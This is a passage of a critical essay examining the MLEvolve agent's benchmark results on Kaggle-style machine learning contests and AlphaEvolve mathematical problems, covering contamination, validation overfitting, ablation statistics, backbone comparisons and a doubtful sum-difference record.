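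Chan and colleagues wrote that their tests guarantee nothing about future models, and in conference slides they called contamination "still a worry". Toledo and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that contamination might have affected their results with DeepSeek-R1 and o3. Du and colleagues did not repeat the familiarity or rewording test with Gemini-3.1-Pro-preview, and no equivalent tests seem to have been published for the other current models that lead the rankings. How much of MLEvolve's medal rate comes from memorized solutions is therefore unknown.

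Finding out would require running MLEvolve on contests that ended after its backbone's training data was collected. Chan and colleagues suggested regularly adding new contests to the benchmark for this reason. Until someone runs that test, the medal rate is better evidence that MLEvolve can carry out known kinds of solution than that it would do equally well on an unfamiliar problem.

### Choosing a program by its validation score

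An agent that follows the rules has to pick its final program by validation score, and after hundreds of attempts the highest score is likely to be partly luck. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between two measures of error:

$$\text{gap}=R(\hat h)-\hat R_{\text{val}}(\hat h)$$

Here ĥ is the model the agent finally reports, R(ĥ) is its average error over all possible data of the same kind, and the second term is its error on the validation data. The gap can grow as the agent keeps using the same validation data to decide what to try next.

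This means that the agent's estimate of its own progress is too optimistic, and that it sometimes submits a program when it has a better one. It doesn't inflate MLEvolve's medal rate, because the medals depend on test data. Toledo and colleagues measured how many medals are lost to poor final choices by leaving the search unchanged and using test scores only to choose the final program. Medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, so in about a tenth of their attempts the agents had written a medal-winning program but submitted a different one.

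The program that did best on the test often ranked near the top by validation score. When the researchers took the three programs with the best validation scores and counted whichever did best on the test, they recovered about ten points. They also tracked AIDE over 24 hours. Its validation results kept improving while its test results levelled off and even fell slightly.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, offer an explanation for that decline. In most earlier agents, each program splits the data and calculates its own score, so one can win because it happened to choose an easy split, or because a bug made its score perfect. The researchers gave their agent, AIRA2, a fixed division instead. It trained on 80% of the labelled data, a hidden 10% guided the search and another hidden 10% determined the final choice. They compared this with letting the programs score themselves,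 on 30 of the MLE-bench contests:

| Method of scoring | Medal rate at 24 hours | Medal rate at 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each program scores itself | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Fixed, hidden data | 57.8% | 61.1% |

The fixed data helped a lot, even though the agent had less to train on. Choosing the final program with the 10% that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with the untouched 10%. If the agent had been memorising quirks of the search data, choosing with the untouched data should have worked clearly better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent scoring caused most of the earlier decline, though they expect real overfitting could still appear with more computation.

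MLEvolve partly guards against this with reviewing agents that check for wrongly computed scores and leaked data. In the bird-call example, the planner also told the coder to keep the same random seed and data split, so the scores before and after the revision are comparable.

But Du and colleagues do not describe a fixed split for all branches, or separate data for the final choice. The eye-disease example suggests that the system can compare scores produced by different validation methods. The planner flagged cross-validation for failing to beat the branch's best "single-fold" score, which comes from one held-back portion of the data. A single portion gives a noisier score than an average over several, so the best score may have been partly luck, and the cross-validated program may have been just as good.

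MLEvolve's search rules can make such luck more harmful, because they direct further attempts toward programs with lucky scores. Separate data for the final choice would let MLEvolve check the scores again before it submits, though the search would still have wasted those attempts. If the gap that Toledo and colleagues found also applies to MLEvolve, this check might gain it several medals without any better programs.

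### The comparison with human medallists

An agent earns a medal on MLE-bench by its place on a leaderboard of people who worked under different conditions. Chan and colleagues say that the comparisons with human baselines "are not apples-to-apples". But they checked that gold-medal solutions gave results consistent with the original leaderboards, so the placings should be roughly right on average, though individual medals are less certain.

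In the eye-disease contest, for example, MLE-bench grades an agent on about 370 photographs taken from Kaggle's training set. Choosing a different few hundred could easily change the agent's score by more than the 0.0002 that kept MARS from a silver medal for several hours. The new split can also leave an agent with less training data. In the whale-call contest, people could train on four days of recordings, but the benchmark gives the agent only two of those days and uses the other two for its test set.

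Agents also have tools that the original contestants lacked. MLEvolve used DINOv3 for a contest held in 2019, years before that network existed. Its H200 GPU has almost nine times the memory of the free 16-gigabyte GPU that Kaggle offers its users, though many contestants use their own machines. A medal-winning score from 2013 or 2019 may be fairly easy to reach with today's pretrained networks. Chan and colleagues' complexity ratings allow for this, but the medal thresholds still come from the original contests.

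Other differences favour the humans. They often had weeks or months, while MLEvolve had 12 hours. They could also usually submit to the public leaderboard up to five times a day and use the scores to check their validation results, which MLEvolve could not do.

Medal rates also don't show how unevenly an agent performs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues calculated the average leaderboard position of MLEvolve's February version across their 30 contests, on a scale where 100 is first place and 0 is last. It won medals in 57.8% of its attempts, but its average position was 64.1. If its medal-winning attempts averaged 90, the others must have averaged about 29, well below the median human competitor.

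## Which parts of MLEvolve account for its results?

An ablation tests what a part of a system contributes by running the system without it. Du and colleagues ablated MLEvolve's three main components and then five smaller mechanisms.

### Removing a main component

Du and colleagues ran the main ablations on the 22 low-complexity contests, removing one component at a time and keeping everything else the same. The beat ratio in the last column is the average share of human competitors whose score the agent beat.

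| Version | Medals (of 22) | Golds | Beat ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MLEvolve | 18 | 12 | 88.4% |
| Without Progressive MCGS | 15 | 9 | 79.9% |
| Without memory | 15 | 11 | 81.9% |
| Without adaptive coding | 16 | 9 | 84.1% |

Two of these tests replaced a component with a simpler method. One used ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with fixed settings instead of Progressive MCGS, and the other generated the whole program in a single step instead of using the planner and coder.

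Every removal made all three measures worse, which is consistent with each component helping. But the differences are only two or three medals, and Du and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars for these tests.

A simple exact test shows how little a gap of three medals can prove. Both versions attempted the same 22 contests, so the only informative ones are those in which one version won a medal and the other didn't. The best case for Progressive MCGS is that there were exactly three of these and the full system won them all. If the component made no difference, each would be a coin toss, and the probability that all three favoured the same version would be

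$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3=0.25$$

If the full system instead won four contests that the reduced version missed, and missed one that it won, the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance would be 0.375. Du and colleagues don't give results for each contest, so the actual probability could be either of these or higher. Researchers usually look for a probability below 0.05, which would take at least six contests that only one version won, even if the full system won them all.

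The main results partly make up for the lack of repeat runs. MLEvolve attempted the same 22 contests three times for its headline score, and the only medal counts that fit the published average and standard error are 17, 18 and 18. The full system's 18 was therefore typical, and the reduced versions that won 15 medals did worse than all three runs. If the reduced versions vary as little as the full system, the loss of three medals is probably real. But they could easily vary more, because a weaker agent may be close to the medal threshold in more contests.

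A single contest can also change a beat ratio by up to 4.5 points. One very bad submission could therefore explain the whole loss from removing adaptive coding. The 8.5-point loss from removing Progressive MCGS would require at least two such submissions.

### Five mechanisms on nine contests

Du and colleagues then switched off individual mechanisms on nine contests: three of low complexity, four medium and two high.

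| Mechanism removed | Medals (of 9) | Beat ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 82.4% |
| Intra-branch evolution | 3 | 75.0% |
| Cross-branch reference | 5 | 75.9% |
| Elite-guided selection | 5 | 71.4% |
| Knowledge base | 4 | 76.1% |
| Global memory | 4 | 73.6% |

Removing intra-branch evolution, in which the language model reviews the recent history of the branch it is working on, lost the most medals. Removing cross-branch reference lost only one medal. The method's name refers to its graph, yet the graph is needed only for sharing between branches, which seems to have mattered less here. An ordinary tree search could also show the language model a branch's own history.

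However, the test of sharing was incomplete. Multi-branch aggregation, which combines programs from several branches, was still on, and the global memory could still pass lessons between branches. When two mechanisms can substitute for each other, removing only one understates its usefulness. Du and colleagues do not report a version in which the only difference was that the branches were completely isolated.

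The mechanisms rank differently by beat ratio. Removing elite-guided selection, which directs late attempts to the three best programs, lowered the ratio most, by 11.0 points, but resulted in only one fewer medal. Du and colleagues infer that this selection mainly improves programs that are already competitive. That is plausible, but the ratio is an average over nine contests, and a fall from first to last place in one of them would lower it by 11.1 points. They also claim that the global memory affects overall quality more than the knowledge base does, but the gap is 2.5 points, which one contest could also produce.

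By the same coin-toss test, the drop from six medals to three has a probability of at least 0.25, and the drop to four has a probability of at least 0.5. A one-medal difference is no evidence. The nine contests also include the leaky hubmap-kidney-segmentation.

I would expect intra-branch evolution to hold up in a larger study, but that is a guess.

### Narrowing and late progress

To check that the search narrows, Du and colleagues measured the effective number of branches within a moving window of attempts. This number fell from 4.8 early in the search to 2.8 later, whereas it stayed near 4.3 with plain Monte Carlo tree search.

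The measurement confirms that the schedule works as intended, but the settings make narrowing almost inevitable. Late in a run, the elite rule makes 80% of the choices and picks from only three programs. If those programs are in three different branches, the rule's fixed odds alone give an effective number of about 2.7 branches. A search that narrowed to the wrong branches would produce a similar curve, so the measurement can't show that narrowing helps.

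Du and colleagues plot the beat ratio over the 12 hours for a selection of contests they call representative. MLEvolve kept improving and reached 98.2%, while plain Monte Carlo tree search levelled off early and ended at about 70%. That gap of about 28 points is more than three times the gap in the 22-contest ablation, so the selection seems to exaggerate MLEvolve's advantage.

The late progress, at least, has independent support. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran MLEvolve and three other agents on 30 contests, MLEvolve was the slowest to level off, though it did not necessarily finish ahead.

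### Search rules or instructions?

Agents usually differ in both their search policy, which chooses the program to revise, and their operators, the instructions and information the language model gets when it drafts, improves or debugs a program. Toledo and colleagues' 2025 study is the best-known attempt to separate the effects of the two.

Toledo and colleagues began with AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy search with Monte Carlo tree search or an evolutionary method. Neither gave any real advantage, and switching off AIDE's memory made almost no difference. They then wrote new operators that had the language model write simple programs first and more complex ones later, gave it a more relevant selection of past attempts, and encouraged longer reasoning. With greedy search, the new operators raised the medal rate on the low-complexity contests from 39.8% to 45.5%. Using Monte Carlo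 tree search instead brought it to about 47%.

The operators therefore contributed nearly six points and the search policy one or two. These are averages over 20 runs per contest with DeepSeek-R1. Toledo and colleagues found that agent rankings can change with only a few runs, and recommend at least ten per contest.

The computing environment mattered even more. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 35.2% of these contests in OpenAI's tests and in 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran it in their own software on an H200.

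MLEvolve's main ablation can't separate the effects of search policy and operators, because removing Progressive MCGS removes parts of both. The nine-contest study comes closer to separating them. MLEvolve won three fewer medals without intra-branch evolution, which is an operator because it changes what the language model sees, and one fewer without elite-guided selection, which is part of the search policy. This fits Toledo and colleagues' finding, but the numbers are too small to add much support for it.

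In a newer comparison, *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks. All six used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same software for editing and running code. Each agent made 100 attempts per task, in three separate rounds. The score is the improvement over a starting program, divided by the range between the worst and best possible results.

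| Agent | Type of search | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then several branches | 0.208 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

AIRA, Toledo and colleagues' agent, also won the fewest head-to-head comparisons. But to make the comparison fair, Zou and colleagues replaced every agent's code editor and removed its auxiliary systems. AIRA may have depended on some of what was removed, so the result doesn't settle how well Monte Carlo tree search works.

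Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search does well when small changes often help and stalls when they rarely do. To test this, they built AdaptiveSearch, a seventh agent that starts with greedy search and switches to several branches once progress stops. Its lead is small and the study reports no significance test, but the result mildly supports MLEvolve's practice of trying something different when a branch stagnates.

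The study by Zou and colleagues is less encouraging about MLEvolve's schedule, which goes in the opposite direction, from many branches to a few, and depends on elapsed time instead of progress. However, they also found that agents that concentrated their changes in a few directions did slightly better, while the number of distinct kinds of program an agent tried had no detectable effect. *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier study with the same benchmark, favoured broad exploration, but it compared only three agents and kept each one's best test result from three rounds, so the newer study is better evidence.

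### Four backbone models

Du and colleagues ran MLEvolve with four language models on eight contests, and no model was best in all of them. Counting ties, Gemini-3.1-Pro-preview and GPT-5.5 each had the best score in three contests, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 each had the best score in two. By beat ratio, DeepSeek led on images (70.7%), GPT-5.5 on text (96.1%) and Kimi on audio (99.3%), while Gemini, the backbone for the headline result, led in none of the three.

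Some of the differences between models were large. In a contest on labelling everyday sounds, Kimi scored 0.759 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.677. The differences were small in the whale-call contest, where all four models scored between 0.993 and 0.995.

Du and colleagues conclude that MLEvolve isn't tied to one language model, which seems right. But they didn't run the same models without MLEvolve, so the test can't show how much of each score comes from the framework. Measuring that would require running several models in several frameworks.

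*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested three frameworks with each of five models, including Gemini-3.1-Pro-preview and GPT-5.5, on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Changing the framework changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, a multi-agent framework beat a simple loop with Anthropic's models but not with Gemini or GPT-5.5. A framework's value can therefore depend on the model, but this result may not apply to MLEvolve, because answering questions is very different from a 12-hour search.

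*MARS* (2026) offers a partial comparison for machine learning contests too. It compares the rival agent MARS with the simpler AIDE framework, which the MARS team ran itself, on what appear to be the 15 high-complexity contests. With Gemini-3-Pro-preview, MARS won medals in 37.8% of attempts and AIDE in 17.8%. Upgrading AIDE from Gemini-2.5-Pro to that model had raised its medal rate by only about two points. The framework therefore mattered far more than the model upgrade here, though AIDE did so badly partly because it failed to produce a valid submission in nearly half of its attempts.

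### MLEvolve against a plain coding agent

Du and colleagues' ablations all compare MLEvolve with weaker versions of itself. Brilliantov and colleagues compared it with Malena, a much simpler system in which a language model works in a single session and can read files, write them and run commands until time runs out. Malena has a few extra tools, such as one for running jobs in the background, but no search tree or team of agents.

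They gave both systems the same language models, 24 hours and one A100, on 30 contests that were mostly of medium complexity. They first repaired four faulty contests, including the kidney contest with the leak. With GLM 5.2, a strong open model, Malena won medals in 62.5% of contests. The best of the published frameworks they tested, a group that included MLEvolve, reached 47.1%.

Malena also outperformed MLEvolve by a wide margin on NatureBench, a set of scientific research tasks. With GLM 5.2, Malena beat the best published result on 21.7% of 40 tasks, compared with 10.8% for MLEvolve. With Kimi K3, the figures were 26.7% and 11.7%.

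Brilliantov and colleagues measured the largest effect when they let the language model work directly with the files and run its own code, which MLEvolve's backbone mostly doesn't do. This could explain why the two sets of results differ. MLEvolve's memory, planner and search may all help a model that can't inspect the data or test its own code, but add little to one that can.

Sharing between agents didn't help Malena either. On 14 contests, three parallel copies won medals 52.4% of the time when they worked independently and 33.3% when they could message each other. A single copy won medals 55.7% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about cross-branch reference, because exchanging messages is different from borrowing finished programs, as MLEvolve does.

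Brilliantov and colleagues designed Malena and acknowledge that they may have tuned it better than the other frameworks, although they did fix bugs in the others. They ran only models they could host on their own machines, so they didn't test MLEvolve with Gemini-3.1-Pro-preview. With Gemma 4 31B, the smallest model in the main comparison, MLEvolve had the higher average medal rate, although the margins of error overlapped. You would expect this if the framework mainly makes up for what a weaker model can't do alone.

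## How does MLEvolve do on mathematical problems?

MLEvolve has 11 reported wins on 15 mathematical problems, but most are tiny, and the largest is hard to accept without seeing the evidence. The problems cover geometry, combinatorics and analysis. The goal in each is to find a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of circles, with the best possible score on an exact measure.

### Searching for a mathematical object

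The problems come from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that runs a loop much like MLEvolve's (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a rough first program and a function that scores its output. AlphaEvolve keeps a pool of programs and uses language models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro) to rewrite the better ones.

The programs usually search for the object instead of specifying it directly. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, mostly this way. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and is given that object's score. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates with little compute. Du and colleagues list these later results as "AlphaEvolve-v2".

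They also compare MLEvolve with three newer or open systems:

- **SimpleTES**, which Ye, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery*, runs many lines of search in parallel, refines each with feedback and keeps the best candidates, using OpenAI's open gpt-oss models.
- **TTT-Discover**, from Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, keeps training its language model on the one problem it is trying to solve.
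- **OpenEvolve** is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

Unlike Kaggle contests, these problems have no hidden test data. An object that meets the conditions proves that its score is achievable, so a high score can't come from a lucky fit to a sample.

### Circles in a square

One problem is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A grid of 25 circles, each with a radius of 0.1, gives a sum of 2.5. A 26th circle with a radius of about 0.041 fits into a gap between four of them, which brings the sum to 2.541. Better arrangements use circles of different sizes.

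Checking an arrangement is easy. Every circle must lie inside the square, and each of the 325 pairs must satisfy

$$\sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2}\ \ge\ r_i+r_j$$

where (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) is the centre of circle i and r<sub>i</sub> is its radius. A simple search program might scatter the circles, shift and resize them until no small change helps, and then start again from another arrangement. The language model tries to write a better searcher, perhaps one with cleverer starting patterns.

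The record before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, SimpleTES 2.635983 and MLEvolve 2.6359830395. MLEvolve's result matches all six decimal places that Du and colleagues give for SimpleTES, so the two systems probably found the same arrangement.

### The first autocorrelation inequality

This problem can be restated in terms of probability. Suppose you draw two numbers independently from the same probability distribution on an interval of length ½ and add them. The sum falls in an interval of length 1, and the problem is to find how flat its distribution can be. A perfectly flat distribution would have a height of 1 everywhere. If the two numbers are uniformly distributed, the sum has a triangular distribution with a peak of 2.

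Formally, the problem concerns the largest constant C<sub>1</sub> for which

$$\max_{t}\,(f*f)(t)\ \ge\ C_1\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2$$

holds for every non-negative function f on the interval from −¼ to ¼. Here f∗f, the autoconvolution of f, is the shape of the sum's distribution. Any particular f gives an upper limit on C<sub>1</sub>, so a lower score is better. The uniform distribution shows that C<sub>1</sub> is at most 2.

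AlphaEvolve used a step function with 600 steps, which looks like a bar chart. For a step function, the peak of f∗f always lies at one of a finite list of points, so a program can compute it directly. AlphaEvolve lowered the limit from 1.5098 to 1.5053, and its later version reached 1.5032. TTT-Discover then reached 1.5028628983, and MLEvolve reached 1.5028628749.

MLEvolve improves on the original AlphaEvolve by about 0.0024, but on TTT-Discover by only 0.00000002. Its result wasn't a record, because Together AI's *EinsteinArena new SOTA*, a collection of results that AI agents found, had already reported 1.50286286 in March 2026, three months before the MLEvolve paper. Mathematicians have proved that C<sub>1</sub> is at least 1.28, so the true value could be much lower than any of these upper bounds.

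### The 11 wins by size

The table compares MLEvolve with the best rival result that Du and colleagues list for each problem. The definitions in the AlphaEvolve paper show whether a higher or lower score is better for each problem except the "variant", which that paper does not define.

| Problem | Better | Best rival | MLEvolve | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and differences, version 1 | Higher | 1.14799 (AlphaEvolve) | 1.19018 | 0.042 |
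| Third autocorrelation inequality, variant | Lower | 1.46876 (AlphaEvolve) | 1.45877 | 0.010 |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon | Lower | 3.93009 (AlphaEvolve) | 3.92848 | 0.0016 |
| Sums and differences, version 2 | Higher | 1.15842 (AlphaEvolve) | 1.15855 | 0.00013 |
| Largest to smallest distance, 16 points (squared ratio) | Lower | 12.889266 (AlphaEvolve) | 12.889230 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Heilbronn problem, convex region | Higher | 0.0309369 (AlphaEvolve) | 0.0309372 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
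| 21 circles in a rectangle | Higher | 2.3658321 (AlphaEvolve) | 2.3658324 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.635983 (SimpleTES) | 2.635983 | None at six decimals |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50286290 (TTT-Discover) | 1.50286287 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| An uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.352099104 (AlphaEvolve) | 0.352099104 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Heilbronn problem, triangle | Higher | 0.03652988988 (AlphaEvolve) | 0.03652988988 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

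MLEvolve clearly beat AlphaEvolve on the hexagon problem, which is to fit 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve had reduced the side of the outer hexagon from 3.943 to 3.930, and MLEvolve reduced it to 3.928. This improvement is about an eighth the size of AlphaEvolve's, but far too large to be a rounding error.

The last two rows are ties. The goal in the Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. For 11 points inside a triangle, the MLEvolve and AlphaEvolve results differ by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is in the last two of the about 16 significant digits that ordinary computer arithmetic keeps.

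For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve built its function from three standard polynomials, so it had three coefficients to choose. Multiplying all three by the same number does not change the score, and Novikov and colleagues also required the combined polynomial to be zero at zero, which leaves one free number. MLEvolve's result agrees with AlphaEvolve's to about ten decimal places, which suggests that it solved the same one-variable problem and optimized the answer slightly further.

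MLEvolve's lead shrinks on other problems when the comparison includes results missing from Du and colleagues' list. Together AI had already reached 12.889230 on the distance problem, which matches MLEvolve's result to six decimal places. On seven of the 11 problems, the only rival results in the comparison come from AlphaEvolve or its later version. SimpleTES has results on seven of the 15 problems, where MLEvolve beats it on three, loses on three and ties on circles.

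The variant of the third autocorrelation inequality has the second-largest margin, but Du and colleagues don't define the variant, so it is hard to tell whether 1.45877 is a mathematically significant result.

### The four losses

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | Best result listed | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 593 (AlphaEvolve) | 592 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8963 | 0.9627 (SimpleTES) | 0.9054 |
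| Third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.45564 | 1.45368 (SimpleTES) | 1.45485 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380923 | 0.380868 (SimpleTES) | 0.380897 |

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, it is six. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians had found an arrangement of 592, and AlphaEvolve found one of 593. MLEvolve only matched the earlier 592.

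The number of spheres gives a search little guidance, because an arrangement that almost has room for another sphere scores no better than one that doesn't come close. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when the score changes smoothly, so that small improvements can guide the search, and sometimes struggles when it doesn't. This may partly explain why MLEvolve stopped at 592, though a scoring function can also reward near misses.

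The second autocorrelation inequality is MLEvolve's worst result by a wide margin. It again concerns the autoconvolution f∗f, and the score would be 1 if f∗f were a perfectly flat block. MLEvolve scored 0.9054, which is better than the original AlphaEvolve, but the later version of AlphaEvolve reached 0.961, TTT-Discover 0.9591 and OpenEvolve 0.9449. This problem has a smooth score, so the explanation for the kissing number doesn't apply.

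The third inequality is like the first, except that f may also take negative values. MLEvolve improved on AlphaEvolve here too, but not on SimpleTES.

In the minimum overlap problem, you split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups and look at the differences between members of one group and members of the other. The aim is to keep any single difference from occurring too often. For large n, this becomes another search for a step function. Together AI's *erdos minimum overlap* (2026) traces the record from 0.380927 in 2016, with 51 bars, to AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 with 95, TTT-Discover's 0.380876 with 600 and Together AI's own 0.380871, also with 600. Finer step functions allow better scores, so some of the progress may have come from using more bars. MLEvolve's 0.380897 falls between AlphaEvolve's result and TTT-Discover's.

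### The sums-and-differences result

MLEvolve's largest gain is on a problem about sets of whole numbers. Take a set U that contains zero and no negative numbers, and write U+U for all the sums of two members and U−U for all the differences. There are often more differences than sums, because 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 are the same but 1 − 3 and 3 − 1 are not. The problem rewards sets with many more differences than sums, relative to the size of the largest member:

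$$\text{score}(U)=1+\frac{\log\left(|U-U|\,/\,|U+U|\right)}{\log\left(2\max(U)+1\right)}$$

Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. For U = {0, 1, 3}, there are six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven differences (every whole number from −3 to 3), so the score is 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. Each score is a lower bound on a constant that describes how far the differences can outnumber the sums in very large sets.

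Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, beat both of AlphaEvolve's results in the month they appeared, using a set too large to write out, which he described by a rule. Zheng (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets*, then raised the bound slightly with a sequence of sets. Du and colleagues do not compare MLEvolve with Gerbicz's or Zheng's result.

| Result | Lower bound | Size of the set |
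|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, version 1 | 1.1480 | 2,003 |
| AlphaEvolve, version 2 | 1.1584 | 54,265 |
| Gerbicz, May 2025 | 1.173050 | More than 10<sup>43546</sup> |
| Zheng, June 2025 | 1.173077 | A sequence of sets |
| MLEvolve, version 1 | 1.1902 | Not given |
| MLEvolve, version 2 | 1.1585 | Not given |

MLEvolve's 1.1585 on version 2 was therefore out of date a year before the paper appeared. Its 1.1902 on version 1 would be a new record. In April 2026, Zheng's bound was still the best in *The Gyamarti-Hennecart-Ruzsa sum-difference constant*, an online list of records for this problem. MLEvolve improved on Zheng's bound by more than 600 times as much as Zheng improved on Gerbicz's. If the largest number in the set were a million, Zheng's bound would mean about 12 times as many differences as sums, and MLEvolve's almost 16 times as many.

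There are good reasons to doubt this, although the known theory doesn't rule it out. The online list gives 1.25 as the most that any set could score under this formula. But both versions of the problem bound the same constant, so a set that scores 1.1902 on version 1 should also have been MLEvolve's answer to version 2, where its reported score is only 1.1585. Du and colleagues may have limited the sets differently in the two versions, but they don't describe any such limits. It would also be odd for the version in which AlphaEvolve used the smaller set to give a much higher score.

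Du and colleagues don't give the set in their paper, and nobody seems to have published a check of it. Novikov and colleagues released the data and checking code for all of their constructions. If Du's set is of ordinary size, anyone who had it could check the result by counting its sums and differences.

One possible explanation is a mistake in the scoring program. For example, very large whole numbers can overflow a computer's standard number format and give false counts. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier, the program that checks and scores each object, critical to AlphaEvolve's results. The scoring program could also have used a different formula. *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets* (Lin and Li, 2026) answers a question that sounds almost the same but compares the sums and differences with the size of the original set. No direct evidence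 supports either explanation, but 1.1902 is better left out of any judgement of MLEvolve until someone produces the set.

### How general is MLEvolve?

Du and colleagues conclude that their "self-evolving mechanism" works beyond machine learning. In one sense it clearly does, since a framework built for Kaggle can run the same loop on problems about circles and step functions. Even without the two ties and the doubtful record, MLEvolve still scores better than the original AlphaEvolve on 11 problems (not quite the same 11 as before).

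One weakness of MLEvolve's rewards is that a tiny improvement on Kaggle may be luck. The mathematical problems have exact scores, so any improvement larger than a rounding error is real.

It is much less clear how much the framework contributed. AlphaEvolve got its scores with Gemini 2.0 models, while MLEvolve's default backbone is Gemini-3.1-Pro-preview, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better with stronger language models. Some older records were also cheap to beat. On one autocorrelation inequality, Georgiev and colleagues beat the best published bound with a small model for a few dollars.

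The systems also had unequal budgets. TTT-Discover makes 25,600 attempts per problem, in 50 rounds of 512, which costs about $500. Du and colleagues don't say whether MLEvolve's usual limits of 500 attempts and 12 hours applied to the mathematical problems. If those limits did apply, MLEvolve's near tie with TTT-Discover on the first autocorrelation inequality is impressive.

Other researchers have made closer comparisons. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave their language model the same 25,600 attempts without further training, to see what the training added. They also gave OpenEvolve that many attempts, but many of its replies were cut off because its prompts had grown too long. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares another open-source agent with OpenEvolve and a third system on matched budgets, and reports that the agent did better on six of nine problems. Du and colleagues report neither an ablation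 nor a test of Gemini without MLEvolve on these problems, so the "self-evolving" part could have contributed a lot or very little.

Later systems also have an advantage because they know which score to beat and can study AlphaEvolve's published constructions or start from them. Du and colleagues don't say whether MLEvolve started from scratch.

The choice of problems also favours this kind of search. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Du and colleagues drew almost all of their 15 problems from these successes, so their results give little evidence of how MLEvolve performs on problems where AlphaEvolve made no progress.

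Someone also has to turn a question into a score before MLEvolve can start. Georgiev and colleagues report that this usually took them no more than a few hours per problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that these experts spent many months finding constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. The time needed probably depends on the problem. "Make the radii add up to as much as possible" is already a score, but many scientific aims are not. Novikov and colleagues had already worked out the scores for nearly all of the problems MLEvolve attempted.

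## What does MLEvolve show about AI doing AI research?

MLEvolve is good evidence that AI can do machine learning engineering when people supply the task and the scoring metric. It is much weaker evidence that AI can do research, which also involves choosing the question, inventing methods that work in other settings and judging what the results prove.

### Engineering and research

In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe engineering as improving the result on one fixed problem by processing data, tuning, debugging and selecting models. They describe machine learning research as producing a new method, such as a new kind of network or a new way to train one, and showing that it works beyond the setting in which it was developed.

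MLEvolve was doing engineering when it replaced focal loss with asymmetric loss in a bird-call program. Inventing asymmetric loss was research because it required a new idea and evidence that the loss would help on other data.

Du and colleagues call MLEvolve's work "machine learning algorithm discovery", which is generous for the Kaggle results. A run ends with a program for one contest, and MLE-bench doesn't check whether any idea in it would help elsewhere. Zou and colleagues similarly complain that the benchmark's emphasis on managing data, organising experiments and formatting submissions may draw attention away from understanding machine learning itself. The word "discovery" fits the mathematical problems better, since a tighter packing of hexagons is new knowledge, but other people had chosen those problems and worked out how to score them.

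The boundary between engineering and research isn't sharp. MLEvolve's planner proposes a reason for a poor score, and the next program acts as an experiment, which looks a lot like research. But MLEvolve only has to raise the score. It added a second network to the eye-disease program on the theory that the first was missing tiny lesions, and it didn't have to find out whether that theory was true. A researcher would have to, because other people might build on the theory.

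### Engineering problems unlike Kaggle's

The most direct evidence on how MLEvolve transfers to scientific problems is the NatureBench test by Brilliantov and colleagues. MLEvolve beat the best published result on only about 11% of the tasks. Evidence on earlier agents is also discouraging.

*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) tests AI agents on 20 challenges from 10 medical imaging competitions. One challenge is to outline stroke damage on MRI scans. Medical scans are often three-dimensional, and a single microscope slide can contain billions of pixels, so preparing the data takes specialist knowledge. The researchers tested three agents (AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent), mainly with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Each agent had 24 hours per challenge, an H100 GPU and a script for checking its own results.

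They placed each agent on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{percentile}=100\left(1-\frac{\text{rank}-1}{n}\right)$$

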